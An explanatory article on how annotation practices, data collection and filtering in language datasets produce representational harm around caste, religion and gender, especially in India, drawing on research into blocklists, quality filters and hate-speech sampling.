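# Annotation bias, dataset provenance and representational harm in language datasets on caste, religion and gender

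## What are annotation bias, dataset provenance and representational harm?

Language datasets are collections of text that engineers use to build and test software such as search engines, translation tools, chatbots and filters for abusive posts. In many of these datasets, an annotator (a person, or now sometimes a language model) has labelled each text, for example as hateful or harmless. Software trained on the labelled texts learns to give similar labels to new ones.

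Annotation bias is a systematic distortion in a dataset's labels. It can come from who the annotators are, the instructions they get, or how the dataset's makers combine their answers. Annotators who all miss the same kind of insult create bias, whereas occasional misclicks add noise. (Older work on agreement statistics uses "annotator bias" more narrowly, for one annotator's habit of choosing a category more often than a colleague does.) Dataset provenance is the record of where the texts and labels came from and how people selected and altered them. Representational harm is the damage a system does to a group by portraying it badly or leaving it out, rather than by refusing its members jobs, loans or services.

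### Caste in brief

Caste is a ranked identity that people inherit at birth. *Caste-hate speech* (Shanmugavelan, 2021) describes how it affects personal rights, access to capital, political participation and ordinary conversation. The English word "caste" covers two South Asian terms, *varna* and *jati*. *Varna* refers to the four broad ranks of Hindu tradition, which are, in descending order, Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra. *Jati* refers to the more than 3,000 communities that people belong to by birth and mostly marry within. Dalits fall outside the four varnas, at the bottom of the hierarchy, and other castes long treated them as untouchable. The word "Dalit" originally meant broken or crushed, and many Dalits now use it for themselves as a sign of growing power.

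Indian law sorts people differently. It sets quotas, known as reservations, in public education and employment for several legal categories. The Scheduled Castes (SC) are chiefly Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities, also called Adivasis. The Other Backward Classes (OBC) are castes in the middle of the hierarchy that remain disadvantaged. Everyone else falls into the General category, which includes most of the dominant castes.

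Estimates of these groups' sizes differ. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) puts SC at 25% of Indians, ST at 9% and OBC at 35%, but elsewhere gives 64% for the three together. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) gives 17% for Dalits, 8% for Adivasis and 40% for OBC. The choice of estimate affects whether a dataset appears to under-represent a caste. A collection of stories in which 17% of the characters were Dalits would look proportionate by the second paper's estimate and about a third short by the first's.

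Caste also exists outside Hinduism. Shanmugavelan describes caste prejudice among South Asian Christians and Muslims, many of them converts from Hinduism or descendants of converts, and notes that Pakistani sanitation workers of the Chura caste are often Christian or Hindu. A dataset that covers caste only among Hindus will miss these Christians and Muslims.

Strangers often infer caste and religion from a name. Sambasivan and colleagues give the examples of Banerjee, which suggests a caste, and Khan, which suggests a religion. Only people who know the local names can do this, and there is no easy way to look them up. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, found no large Indian resource that links names to groups in the way US census data link names to race, and no authoritative list of the thousands of caste identities.

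### One post, from the platform to the model

Suppose a young doctor from a Dalit family posts a photograph of her first day at a government hospital. A stranger replies in Hindi, typed in Latin letters with some English mixed in: "So fair, such good English, you don't look like a quota doctor at all!"

The doctor and the reply are invented, but Savita Ali, a Dalit lawyer whom Shanmugavelan interviewed, described similar remarks from colleagues, who act surprised at her lighter skin and tell her she doesn't look like a Dalit. Another interviewee, the activist Riya Singh, counted any debate about reservations as caste-hate speech. The reply contains no slur, but its praise is insulting because it implies that Dalits are normally dark, speak poor English and owe their posts to quotas. It also judges a woman doctor by her looks.

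A team is now building a filter for hateful posts. Such posts are rare, so the team searches the platform for posts containing words from a list of abusive terms. The search finds posts with "pariah" and "junglee", two slurs that Sambasivan and colleagues report as common online, but misses the reply to the doctor. Assume that the reply enters the dataset anyway, through a small random sample that the team adds for balance. Neither method can collect writing from people who are not online. When Sambasivan and colleagues wrote, half of India's population had no internet access, and that half consisted mainly of women, rural communities and Adivasis.

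In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use the term "representation bias" for cases where a dataset contains too few examples from some part of the population the system will be used on. They distinguish it from historical bias, which would remain even with perfect sampling because the society that produced the data was already unequal.

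Cleaning comes next. A program that guesses each text's language may discard the reply as neither proper Hindi nor proper English. If the reply is kept, a privacy script removes the user names and the photograph. This is sensible for the doctor's safety, but it also removes the surname from which local readers knew who she was, leaving only a remark about an unnamed person's complexion and English.

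The team then writes instructions, working from an American template that defines hate as an attack on someone's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability, but doesn't mention caste. Even if the team added caste, the right label would depend on how it defined hate. Shanmugavelan counts any communication that displays caste hierarchy or invokes humiliation, which covers the reply. The UN's 2020 strategy on hate speech covers pejorative language about a person's "descent", which includes caste, so the reply probably counts there too. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban only advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement, and the reply doesn't meet that standard. The team has therefore settled much of the outcome before annotation begins. In *Bias in, Bias out*, Cui, Huang and Adel (2025) call distortions that come from the instructions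 "instruction bias", and separate them from annotator bias and from contextual and cultural bias.

Three people label the reply. Meena, who grew up in a Dalit family in Nagpur, has heard the remark before and marks it hateful. Rohit, from a Brahmin family in Pune, takes it for a clumsy compliment and marks it harmless. Grace, who works for an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, doesn't know what a quota doctor is, finds no mention of caste in the instructions, and also marks it harmless. Although the two harmless votes alone wouldn't show the difference, in Cui and colleagues' terms Rohit's looks like annotator bias, while Grace's looks like a cultural mismatch that the instructions made worse.

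The example also matches the annotators' labels to their backgrounds too neatly. Rohit might have recognised the insult at once because he had heard classmates talk this way, and Meena might have found it rude but not bad enough to meet the definition. Only data, not an invented example, can show how far caste, religion or gender predicts the labels people give.

Replacing human annotators with language models wouldn't remove annotation bias. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models as annotators of Bangla hate speech, giving them instructions but no worked examples. The models showed widespread bias, often confused one label with another, and changed their answers when the instructions were slightly reworded.

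The team keeps only the majority's label for each text. Two of the three people chose "harmless", so that becomes the reply's gold label in the dataset. If the team had released disaggregated labels, meaning every annotator's answer separately, a later user could at least have seen that Meena objected.

A model trained on many such examples learns to let such remarks through. The test won't catch the mistake, because the team tests the model on texts that it held back from the same dataset. There too the gold labels call veiled caste insults harmless, so the model scores a point each time it agrees. Then a platform installs the filter. When the doctor reports the reply, an overworked moderator sees a low score and closes the case. Suresh and Guttag use the term evaluation bias for trouble that arises from unsuitable test data or measures, and deployment bias for trouble in how people use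 or interpret the finished system. (Their "aggregation bias", confusingly, has nothing to do with merging votes. It means fitting a single model to populations that need different ones.)

Collecting more posts about Dalit women, the obvious fix, may achieve nothing. Suresh and Guttag illustrate why with a hypothetical example. One engineer has a smile detector that fails on women, and adding more pictures of women improves it. A co-worker has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates, but adding more women changes nothing because he trains it on scores from people who underrate women. The reply to the doctor has the same problem as the co-worker's model. If the same sort of people labelled ten thousand more posts under the same instructions, the new data would reinforce the model's mistake.

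### Agreement, and what alpha measures

Could the team have noticed? Its usual check is inter-annotator agreement, that is, how often annotators give the same text the same label. Raw percentages flatter, though. Two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

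The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can fall below 0 when annotators disagree systematically. The measure works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, so it suits projects where each person labels only some of the texts.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into 0 or 1. They agree on six items, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 answers include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so the chance that two answers drawn at random differ is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095, which means their 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance. If 1 means "hateful", the low alpha reflects the fact that five of their six agreements are on harmless items and only one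 is on a hateful item.

The score also depends on whether small disagreements count less than large ones. For a single set of ratings from 1 to 5, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 if all disagreements count equally, 0.815 if the ratings are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if the numerical distances between them count. Anyone comparing the alphas of two datasets needs to know which version each team used.

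More importantly, alpha measures whether annotators agree, and people can agree on a mistake. Three annotators in Grace's position would probably have mislabelled the reply, and hundreds like it, in the same way. A low alpha may come from careless work, vague instructions, or a real dispute about what counts as an insult.

Provenance lets an outsider tell these apart. For the reply to the doctor, a full record would include the list of search words, the language filter, the removal of the surname, the exact instructions, some account of what the annotators knew, and their three votes. With that record, a critic could point out that the instructions omit the word "caste", which no one could tell from the sentence and its "harmless" label alone.

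Some of the information in this record is awkward to collect. A survey of South Asians in the United States, cited by Shanmugavelan, found that Dalits worried more than any other group of respondents about colleagues learning their caste. An annotator like Meena may have good reason not to tell an employer her caste.

### Kinds of representational harm

The doctor has lost neither a job nor a loan, but the filter may still have done representational harm. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when people look up African American names. The search engine does representational harm by spreading a racial stereotype, even if no lender sees the advertisements. If a lender turns somebody down because of them, that refusal is an allocative harm (others write "allocational").

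The usual list of types of representational harm goes back to Kate Crawford, who gave a keynote on bias at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017 (AI Now Institute, *the trouble with bias*). The definitions here follow Seth and colleagues' restatement.

| Type | Caste | Religion | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stereotyping**: pinning a trait on all members of a group | A story generator makes every Dalit character a sanitation worker | A safety app marks Muslim neighbourhoods as unsafe | A translator turns "She is a doctor" into "He is a doctor" |
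| **Denigration**: using demeaning terms for a group | A chatbot uses the name of a caste as an insult | An autocomplete feature offers a slur for Muslims | A reply generator answers a woman politician with sexual abuse |
| **Non-recognition**: failing to register that a group exists | A hate-speech filter has no category for caste | A census-style tagger files Jains under "Hindu" | A model built around family units cannot make sense of a hijra household |
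| **Under-representation**: giving a group too little presence | Stories about Indian weddings seldom feature minoritised castes | The same stories rarely feature Sikhs, Buddhists or Jains | A corpus taken from the Indian web holds less writing by women |

Some of these entries have a documented basis, and the others are illustrations. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) lists the translation error, which appeared when someone translated two English sentences into Hungarian and back. The safety apps and the hijra households (hijras are a marginalised intersex or transgender community) come from interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues, who also report that 67% of India's internet users were male. The missing castes and religions come from the story experiment by Seth and colleagues.

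The list is one way of sorting harms, and later papers have revised it. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) has a fifth type, ex-nomination, in which the dominant group is treated as the norm because it goes unnamed. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) replaces "denigration" with "disparagement" because the older word carries a metaphor of blackening. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) includes denying people the chance to identify themselves and treating social categories as fixed and inherent. A dataset that assigned people a caste based on their surnames would arguably do both.

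Researchers also draw the lines between types of harm differently, so a reader learns little from the name of a type alone. When a system works less well for one group, Sun and colleagues classify that as allocation harm, while Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, classify it as representational harm. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* puts it in a separate category, quality of service.

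### Harmful to whom, and why

Blodgett and colleagues made a similar complaint about the whole field. They read 146 papers on bias in language software, all from before May 2020, and classified each by the harm that motivated it and the harm its method addressed. A third of the papers gave several motivations, 16% gave only vague ones or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as poor performance. The mismatch between motivation and method was worst for allocational harm, which is unfair access to things like jobs or credit. Thirty papers cited it, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers would find a stereotype in their data and speculate about its effect on a future hiring tool without measuring that effect.

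Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask authors to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and to explain the values behind that judgement. They also want authors to treat representational harm as harmful in itself, not only because it might lead to something like a lost job. They argue that language helps maintain social hierarchies by labelling groups, passing on beliefs about them, and marking some people's speech as inferior. They base this argument on sociolinguistics and related fields and did not measure the effect in the 146 papers.

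Blodgett and colleagues give the example of research on African-American English. Several papers had shown that standard tools handle the dialect badly, without discussing the consequences. Two others found that toxicity filters rate tweets in the dialect as more offensive, and described what might result: readers may think worse of the dialect, platforms may remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Blodgett and colleagues prefer this second approach, but they fault both papers for leaving out the history of racism that makes the dialect a target.

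For the reply to the doctor, "the filter has a caste bias" would fail their test. A statement that passes might be: "The filter lets through caste insults that contain no slur. This harms Dalit women, who have to read such remarks, argue with them or leave the platform. It is wrong because it helps to maintain a ranking of people by birth." Someone who worries about platforms deleting too much may still object that a backhanded compliment should stay up, but the two sides would then be arguing openly about values instead of about an accuracy score.

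### Why a US list of protected groups does not carry over

Answering "to whom" requires a list of groups, and researchers tend to use an American one. Sambasivan and colleagues counted 138 papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness. Only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and only one engaged with such a country substantively. Sambasivan and colleagues also interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, each with 10 to 30 years of experience with marginalised communities or social justice, and analysed AI systems in use in India.

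The plainest gap is the absence of caste. American firms had little legal reason to add it, since, as Shanmugavelan noted, the United States had no law in 2021 that made caste discrimination a crime. But adding caste isn't enough, because the familiar categories also mean different things in India. Christianity is typically the majority religion in the West, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that only 2.3% of Indians are Christian, so a test that treats Christians as the dominant group has the relation backwards there. Gender data also go wrong in ways that a Western designer may not expect. Women often borrow phones, so a phone number doesn't identify one person, and in door-to-door surveys the male head of a household often answers for the women, whose forms then show his answers as theirs.

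The signals of group membership also differ between India and the United States. In the United States, a postal code is often a rough guide to race because of residential segregation. Postal codes are less useful in India, where many contain both slums and expensive houses. Skin tone is a weaker signal of group membership in India than of race in the United States, but surnames are a strong one.

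In a small experiment, Bhatt and colleagues showed that a bias test can miss stereotypes if it uses names from the wrong culture. They measured how strongly two language models, mBERT and MuRIL, tied people's names to gendered associations. MuRIL was trained on more Indian text. It looked less biased than mBERT when tested with American names, but showed more stereotyped associations when tested with Indian names.

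The US and India also differ on what counts as a fair outcome. Common fairness measures draw on US civil rights law, and the US Supreme Court has banned various kinds of quota. India's constitution provides for quotas, known as reservations, and nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed mentioned them as a possible model for fair algorithms.

Sambasivan and colleagues doubt that better lists will be enough. They warn that adjusting models to Indian categories can become window dressing while the engineers remain far from the people in the data. Their interviewees described these engineers as largely men of privileged caste and class. The researchers were also somewhat removed from the people in the data. They all worked at Google, interviewed experts in English, and describe themselves as privileged by class, caste or both. Their study is therefore better evidence of which categories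 are missing than of how often the omissions harm people.

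## Whose writing is collected, and whose is left out?

Annotators can only label texts that somebody has collected. A hate-speech dataset may need only a few thousand posts, but the language models behind most current text-processing software first learn from a pretraining corpus, a collection of billions of unlabelled words. Developers build these corpora mainly from web crawls, Wikipedia, books, news and social media. For Indian languages, they add text translated from English. They then filter out text that looks offensive or badly written.

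A group's writing can be underrepresented in a corpus because its members publish little that a crawler can find, or because a filter deletes what they did publish. The group can also appear mostly in other people's writing, so a corpus could mention Dalits thousands of times and contain hardly anything by a Dalit author.

### Web crawls

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes copies of a large part of the public web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, an English corpus made from the April 2019 copy. C4 holds 365 million documents and about 156 billion tokens, counted here as words and punctuation marks.

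Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India has the second-largest English-speaking population, yet it had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Pakistan had 0.06% as many and Nigeria 0.03%. Server location is a rough guide to authorship, since an Indian newspaper may rent servers abroad, so the true Indian share is probably higher.

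*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examines who is written about. It matches the names in five samples of the August 2024 crawl, each of about 103,000 English documents, to a database of 10.8 million people. In an average sample, 67% of the mentions were of Western men, 17% of Western women, 12% of "post-colonial" men and 4% of post-colonial women. "Post-colonial" here means people from formerly colonised countries or from minorities such as African Americans. The method only finds people who have an entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and the underlying sources already hold more men and more Westerners. The percentages therefore describe the coverage of well-known people and can't show how often the web mentions others, such as village health workers.

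### Wikipedia

Nearly every large corpus includes Wikipedia, and many developers treat it as a model of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on who writes it. Anyone can edit the site, but a small number of people write most of it. Women have long been scarce among the editors, and few editors live in rural areas. The articles have a similar slant. The ten people mentioned most often on English Wikipedia are seven US presidents, two figures from Christianity, and Queen Victoria.

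Indian-language editions of Wikipedia are much smaller. The Hindi edition had 153,000 articles in November 2022, according to *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022). A team that wants billions of words of Hindi therefore has to look elsewhere, usually to the news.

### News archives

Doddapaneni and colleagues chose news articles as the main source for IndicCorp v2, a corpus of 20.9 billion tokens in 23 Indian languages and Indian English. News is plentiful and carefully edited, but a survey by Oxfam India and the news site Newslaundry, cited in *Towards Anticaste Internet* (Yatharth, 2023), found that people from dominant castes held about 90% of leadership posts in Indian newsrooms and that no Dalit or Adivasi headed a mainstream outlet.

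Caste also gets little space in print. In *Bahujan Digital Publishing Infrastructures* (2025), Yatharth cites a review by Pranjali Kureel in which 10 of 972 front-page articles covered caste issues. ("Bahujan", literally "majority", is a collective name for the SC, ST and OBC communities.) Yatharth says traditional coverage consists mostly of reports of extreme caste violence and debates about caste in elections. In text collected from such coverage, Dalit women would appear far more often as victims of violence than as doctors or other professionals.

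The choice of newspaper matters too. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that contained the word "Jewish" or "Arab". Around "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, against 65.7% around "Arab". In *New York Times* articles the gap narrowed to 4.5 percentage points. In Al Jazeera articles there was no gap, but only because both groups appeared in grim stories, with about 42% positive words each. Equal scores therefore don't prove that a portrayal is flattering, or even fair. The overall gap of 7.5 points also depended on the word list, shrinking to 2.0 and 1.4 points with two other lists.

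### Social media

Social media posts don't need an editor's approval, as news articles do, but posting requires a phone, a data plan and some privacy. In the 2023 paper, Yatharth reports that digital access is significantly lower among Bahujans than among dominant castes, and lower still among Bahujan women, but gives no percentages. English education, as well as money, accounts for part of the gap.

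Yatharth interviewed people who run ten Bahujan publishing projects, each with 1,000 to 100,000 followers. Most of the projects relied on platforms such as Instagram because a website takes money, time and skill. They published memes, infographics, podcasts and videos as well as text. Earlier anti-caste writers and performers also worked outside formal publishing, which dominant castes controlled, and used pamphlets, folk songs and theatre instead. A crawler that saves only text will miss most of these projects' work, including the words inside infographics.

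Abuse keeps some writing offline. The publishers described casteist insults, and rape threats against women and gender-queer people. Some took long breaks to protect their mental health. They also suspected platforms of shadowbanning them (quietly showing their posts to fewer people), and some used euphemisms to get round this. These are the publishers' own accounts, and Yatharth didn't measure the platforms' behaviour. The interviews also leave out people who had already left because of abuse.

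Developers also use social media to choose web pages. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit's users in 2016 were 71% male and mostly under 30. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the web domains in OpenWebText, an open copy of that collection, supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* supplying the most.

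### Text translated from English

When a language has too little text online, developers can generate more. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes Sangraha, a corpus of 251 billion tokens in 22 languages. About 163 billion of them, or 65%, are synthetic. The team used software to translate English Wikimedia text into 14 Indian languages, which produced nearly 90 billion tokens. They then converted the translations into Latin letters, because many Indians type their languages that way, which added about 72 billion more.

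Synthetic text makes up 28% of Sangraha's Hindi and 97% of its Assamese. A model trained on the Assamese portion would learn from fluent sentences about American presidents, but from little that an Assamese speaker chose to write. Translated articles still reflect what their original writers thought worth covering.

Translation also left out some of the languages with the least text. Santali, the language of one of India's largest Adivasi peoples, has 0.3 million tokens in Sangraha, none of them synthetic, whereas Hindi has 34,500 million. The argument for translation is that without it, a model may barely work in Assamese. Sangraha also includes native Hindi text transcribed from about 80,000 hours of YouTube audio, which could bring in people who speak more than they write.

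### Blocklists

Dataset makers then filter the text they have collected. The bluntest filter is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words. C4's makers used one that was first compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. They deleted every document that contained a listed word, such as "porn" or "sex".

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the forbidden-word filter to see what it had removed. The filter had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the rest averaged only about 430. A long document has more chances to contain a forbidden word, so the filter is more likely to remove long texts such as court judgments, medical guides and life stories.

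Next they sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care.

They also tested 22 patterns for identity terms, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each term they calculated its pointwise mutual information with deletion:

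PMI = log [ P(term and deletion) ÷ (P(term) × P(deletion)) ]

A score of 0 means that the blocklist deletes documents with the term at the average rate, and a positive score means that it deletes them more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", scored highest. The blocklist can delete documents with these words even if it doesn't contain them, since it can remove a page about same-sex marriage for the word "sex". Dodge and colleagues then read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay". They found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled documents were therefore of the kind the list's makers wanted to remove, but the list also deleted a good deal of harmless writing about gay people.

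For the best-known result, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) guessed which dialect of English each document used. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents it labeled African-American English, 32% of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those it labeled White-aligned English.

Later work weakens the 42% figure. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African-American English to check C4 documents that the same classifier had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents picked out with 50 to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those picked out with over 90% confidence. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the 42% partly measures the deletion of pages about hip hop. But the blocklist also affected the dialect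 itself. All the grammatical features that Deas and colleagues tracked, such as "he running" for "he is running", became rarer after filtering.

Of the texts left in C4 that showed features of the dialect, the speakers judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating Black slang in advertisements. The speakers marked 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed on this no better than chance, so that figure is weak evidence.

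A caste blocklist would have the same problem. If it contained common slurs, it would delete a Dalit woman's account of the names her classmates called her but keep the reply to the doctor, which contains no slur. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists for web corpora partly for this reason.

### Quality filters

A subtler method is the quality filter, which OpenAI trained for GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, to recognise documents that resembled the company's preferred sources. Gururangan and colleagues built a replica. They trained a simple statistical classifier on 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, labelled as high quality, and 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text, labelled as low quality. The classifier learned which words and phrases distinguished the two, and could then estimate the probability that a new document was "high quality".

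To find out whose writing scored well, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 high-school newspapers across the US and linked each school to public data about its area. They then ran a regression on the average scores of 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

Articles scored higher if the school was large, public or urban, and if it stood in an area with expensive homes and many graduates. Each effect was modest. Where local home values were twice as high, the average score was 1 percentage point higher, and the same was true where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. But the effects add up. Gururangan and colleagues' estimates can be used to compare a school in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, with one in a wholly rural county, where the figures are 20%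 and $100,000. The urban school's articles would score about 12 points higher, other things being equal.

Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter with other standards of quality, because schools with more money might simply produce better writing. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sites. Its scores for English-proficiency essays barely correlated with those of human examiners (0.12) and depended far more on an essay's topic than on its grade. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below prize-winning non-fiction. In the school newspapers, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points above pieces about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The filter seems to have measured resemblance to edited news more than merit in the writing.

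The study covers only schools that used the same website template, and the factors in its regression explained just 14% of the variation between them. It covers American teenagers, so none of its numbers apply to caste.

### Filters in newer corpora

In more recent tests, the direction of the bias depended on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over their web samples and counted how many mentions of each group were removed. Two of the filters match text against word lists, the C4 blocklist and a list of slurs from the HateBase database. Three are toxicity classifiers, which estimate how abusive a sentence is, and two are quality filters that work like GPT-3's.

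| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Perspective | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
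| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women scarcer in training data, which is true of most of the filters in the first five rows. But the quality filters remove far more text and remove more mentions of men. If a developer applied the C4 blocklist and then the Wikipedia-based filter, and the two acted independently, women's share of the mentions would barely change, from 21.5% to 21.7%.

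The choice of women may matter more than the number. Among the Western women whom the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and among post-colonial women "model" was unusually common. The quality filters did not make the text much safer either. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but kept about 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

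*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people against 48.5% for cisgender people. The HateBase list had flagged a smaller share for transgender people (3.5%) than for cisgender people (5.7%), because it contains few terms related to transgender people. These percentages show which filters caught the sentences in this already flagged sample, not how much of all writing about women is removed.

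Two linguistics students also read a sample of 500 sentences from the same crawl, some of which no filter had flagged. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower. The study didn't test religion or caste.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African-American English than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a Wikipedia standard always hurts marginalised writers. The filters may have reacted to something other than dialect, such as topic, since the same unreliable classifier had chosen the documents.

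### Filters in Indian-language corpora

Makers of Indian corpora use the same tools. For IndicCorp v2, Doddapaneni and colleagues had staff compile offensive words and phrases in 17 languages, then merged the result with a list covering 209 languages. Filtering with the combined list cut the corpus by almost 10%, from 23.1 to 20.9 billion tokens. *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) describes a similar list, which was also converted into Latin letters to catch Hindi abuse typed on an English keyboard. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a dataset of mixed Hindi and English, excludes sentences flagged by two tools that detect profanity and hate speech.

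A count of deleted tokens doesn't show whether they came from abuse of Dalits or from Dalits' complaints about abuse. Blocklists are riskier in South Asia than in the C4 case because the name of a caste can be used as an insult. A blocklist that includes such a name would remove the insults along with the community's own histories, legal documents and matrimonial advertisements.

Sangraha's makers also used a version of the quality filter. For each language, they trained a small model on 200,000 approved documents from websites that volunteers had checked and from sources such as books, parliamentary debates and school textbooks. The model gave each document a perplexity score, which is higher the worse the model predicts the document's words. The makers set the cut-off so that a fifth of a separate batch of approved documents would fail. The filter discarded 3% of the Telugu documents, 11%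 of the Hindi and 41% of the Malayalam from two existing web collections.

High perplexity can mean that text is garbled, or that it contains a regional dialect, or slang that textbooks and parliamentary records don't contain. Researchers could test whether filtering removes more Dalit writing by repeating the school-newspaper experiment with, for example, Dalit and mainstream magazines in the same language, and comparing how many articles from each pass the filter.

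### Searching for slurs

Hate-speech datasets have the opposite problem, because their makers look for abuse. A team that labelled random posts would spend most of its budget on posts that contain no abuse, so teams usually search for slurs instead, as in the earlier example.

A hypothetical platform has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 express contempt for Dalits. Of these, 200 contain a slur and the other 800 are polite or coded. Another 100 posts contain a slur without contempt, mostly because Dalits are quoting what people have called them. The team's search finds all 300 posts with slurs. The team then adds 300 random posts for balance, about three of which are contemptuous. In this example, the annotators label every post correctly.

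Suppose also that 2,000 posts on the platform contain the word "Dalit" and 140 of them are contemptuous. The search finds 120 posts with the word, 100 of them contemptuous, and the random sample adds about six more.

| | On the platform | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 600 |
| Contemptuous posts | 1,000 (1%) | about 203 (34%) |
| Share of contemptuous posts with no slur | 80% | about 1% |
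| Share of posts with the word "Dalit" that are contemptuous | 7% | about 80% |

A model trained on this dataset would get only two or three examples of coded contempt. It would also learn that the word "Dalit" is a strong sign of hate, and might then flag a post announcing a Dalit literature festival. A test drawn from the same 600 posts would not reveal either fault. A filter that flagged every post with a slur would catch about 99% of the contempt in the dataset but only 20% of it on the platform.

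The numbers are invented, and another platform would give different ones. The size of the error depends mostly on what share of contemptuous posts contain no slur, which a team can only estimate by labelling some random posts. Without the search, the team would have to label about 20,000 random posts on this platform to find 200 contemptuous ones. A larger random sample would help, as would search terms for coded insults such as "quota doctor", if somebody on the team knows them.

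### What developers disclose

Outsiders can spot these problems only if developers say what they collected and deleted. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that disclosure had got worse. C4's developers had let outsiders compare its filtered and unfiltered versions. In 2023 and 2024, the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, described no method for filtering harmful text from the training data. The report on Google's Gemma mentioned "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming them.

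The legal origin of the texts can be equally unclear. Gururangan and colleagues note that Books3, a collection in the open corpus called the Pile, appears to come from a file-sharing download of copyrighted e-books. OpenAI didn't identify the source of GPT-3's books. Without this information, nobody can ask the writers for permission or count how many were women or came from India.

Dodge and colleagues ask developers to document where the texts came from, what they contain, and what the filters removed. Developers most often omit the last, although it can take little work to provide. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes GigaLekh, a Hindi corpus of 83.6 million documents. Its makers removed 498,892 documents with high toxicity scores but kept them as a separate subset for research. A Hindi reader who knows the relevant caste names could search that subset and see whose writing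 the filter had removed.

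## Do annotators' identities and attitudes change the labels they give?

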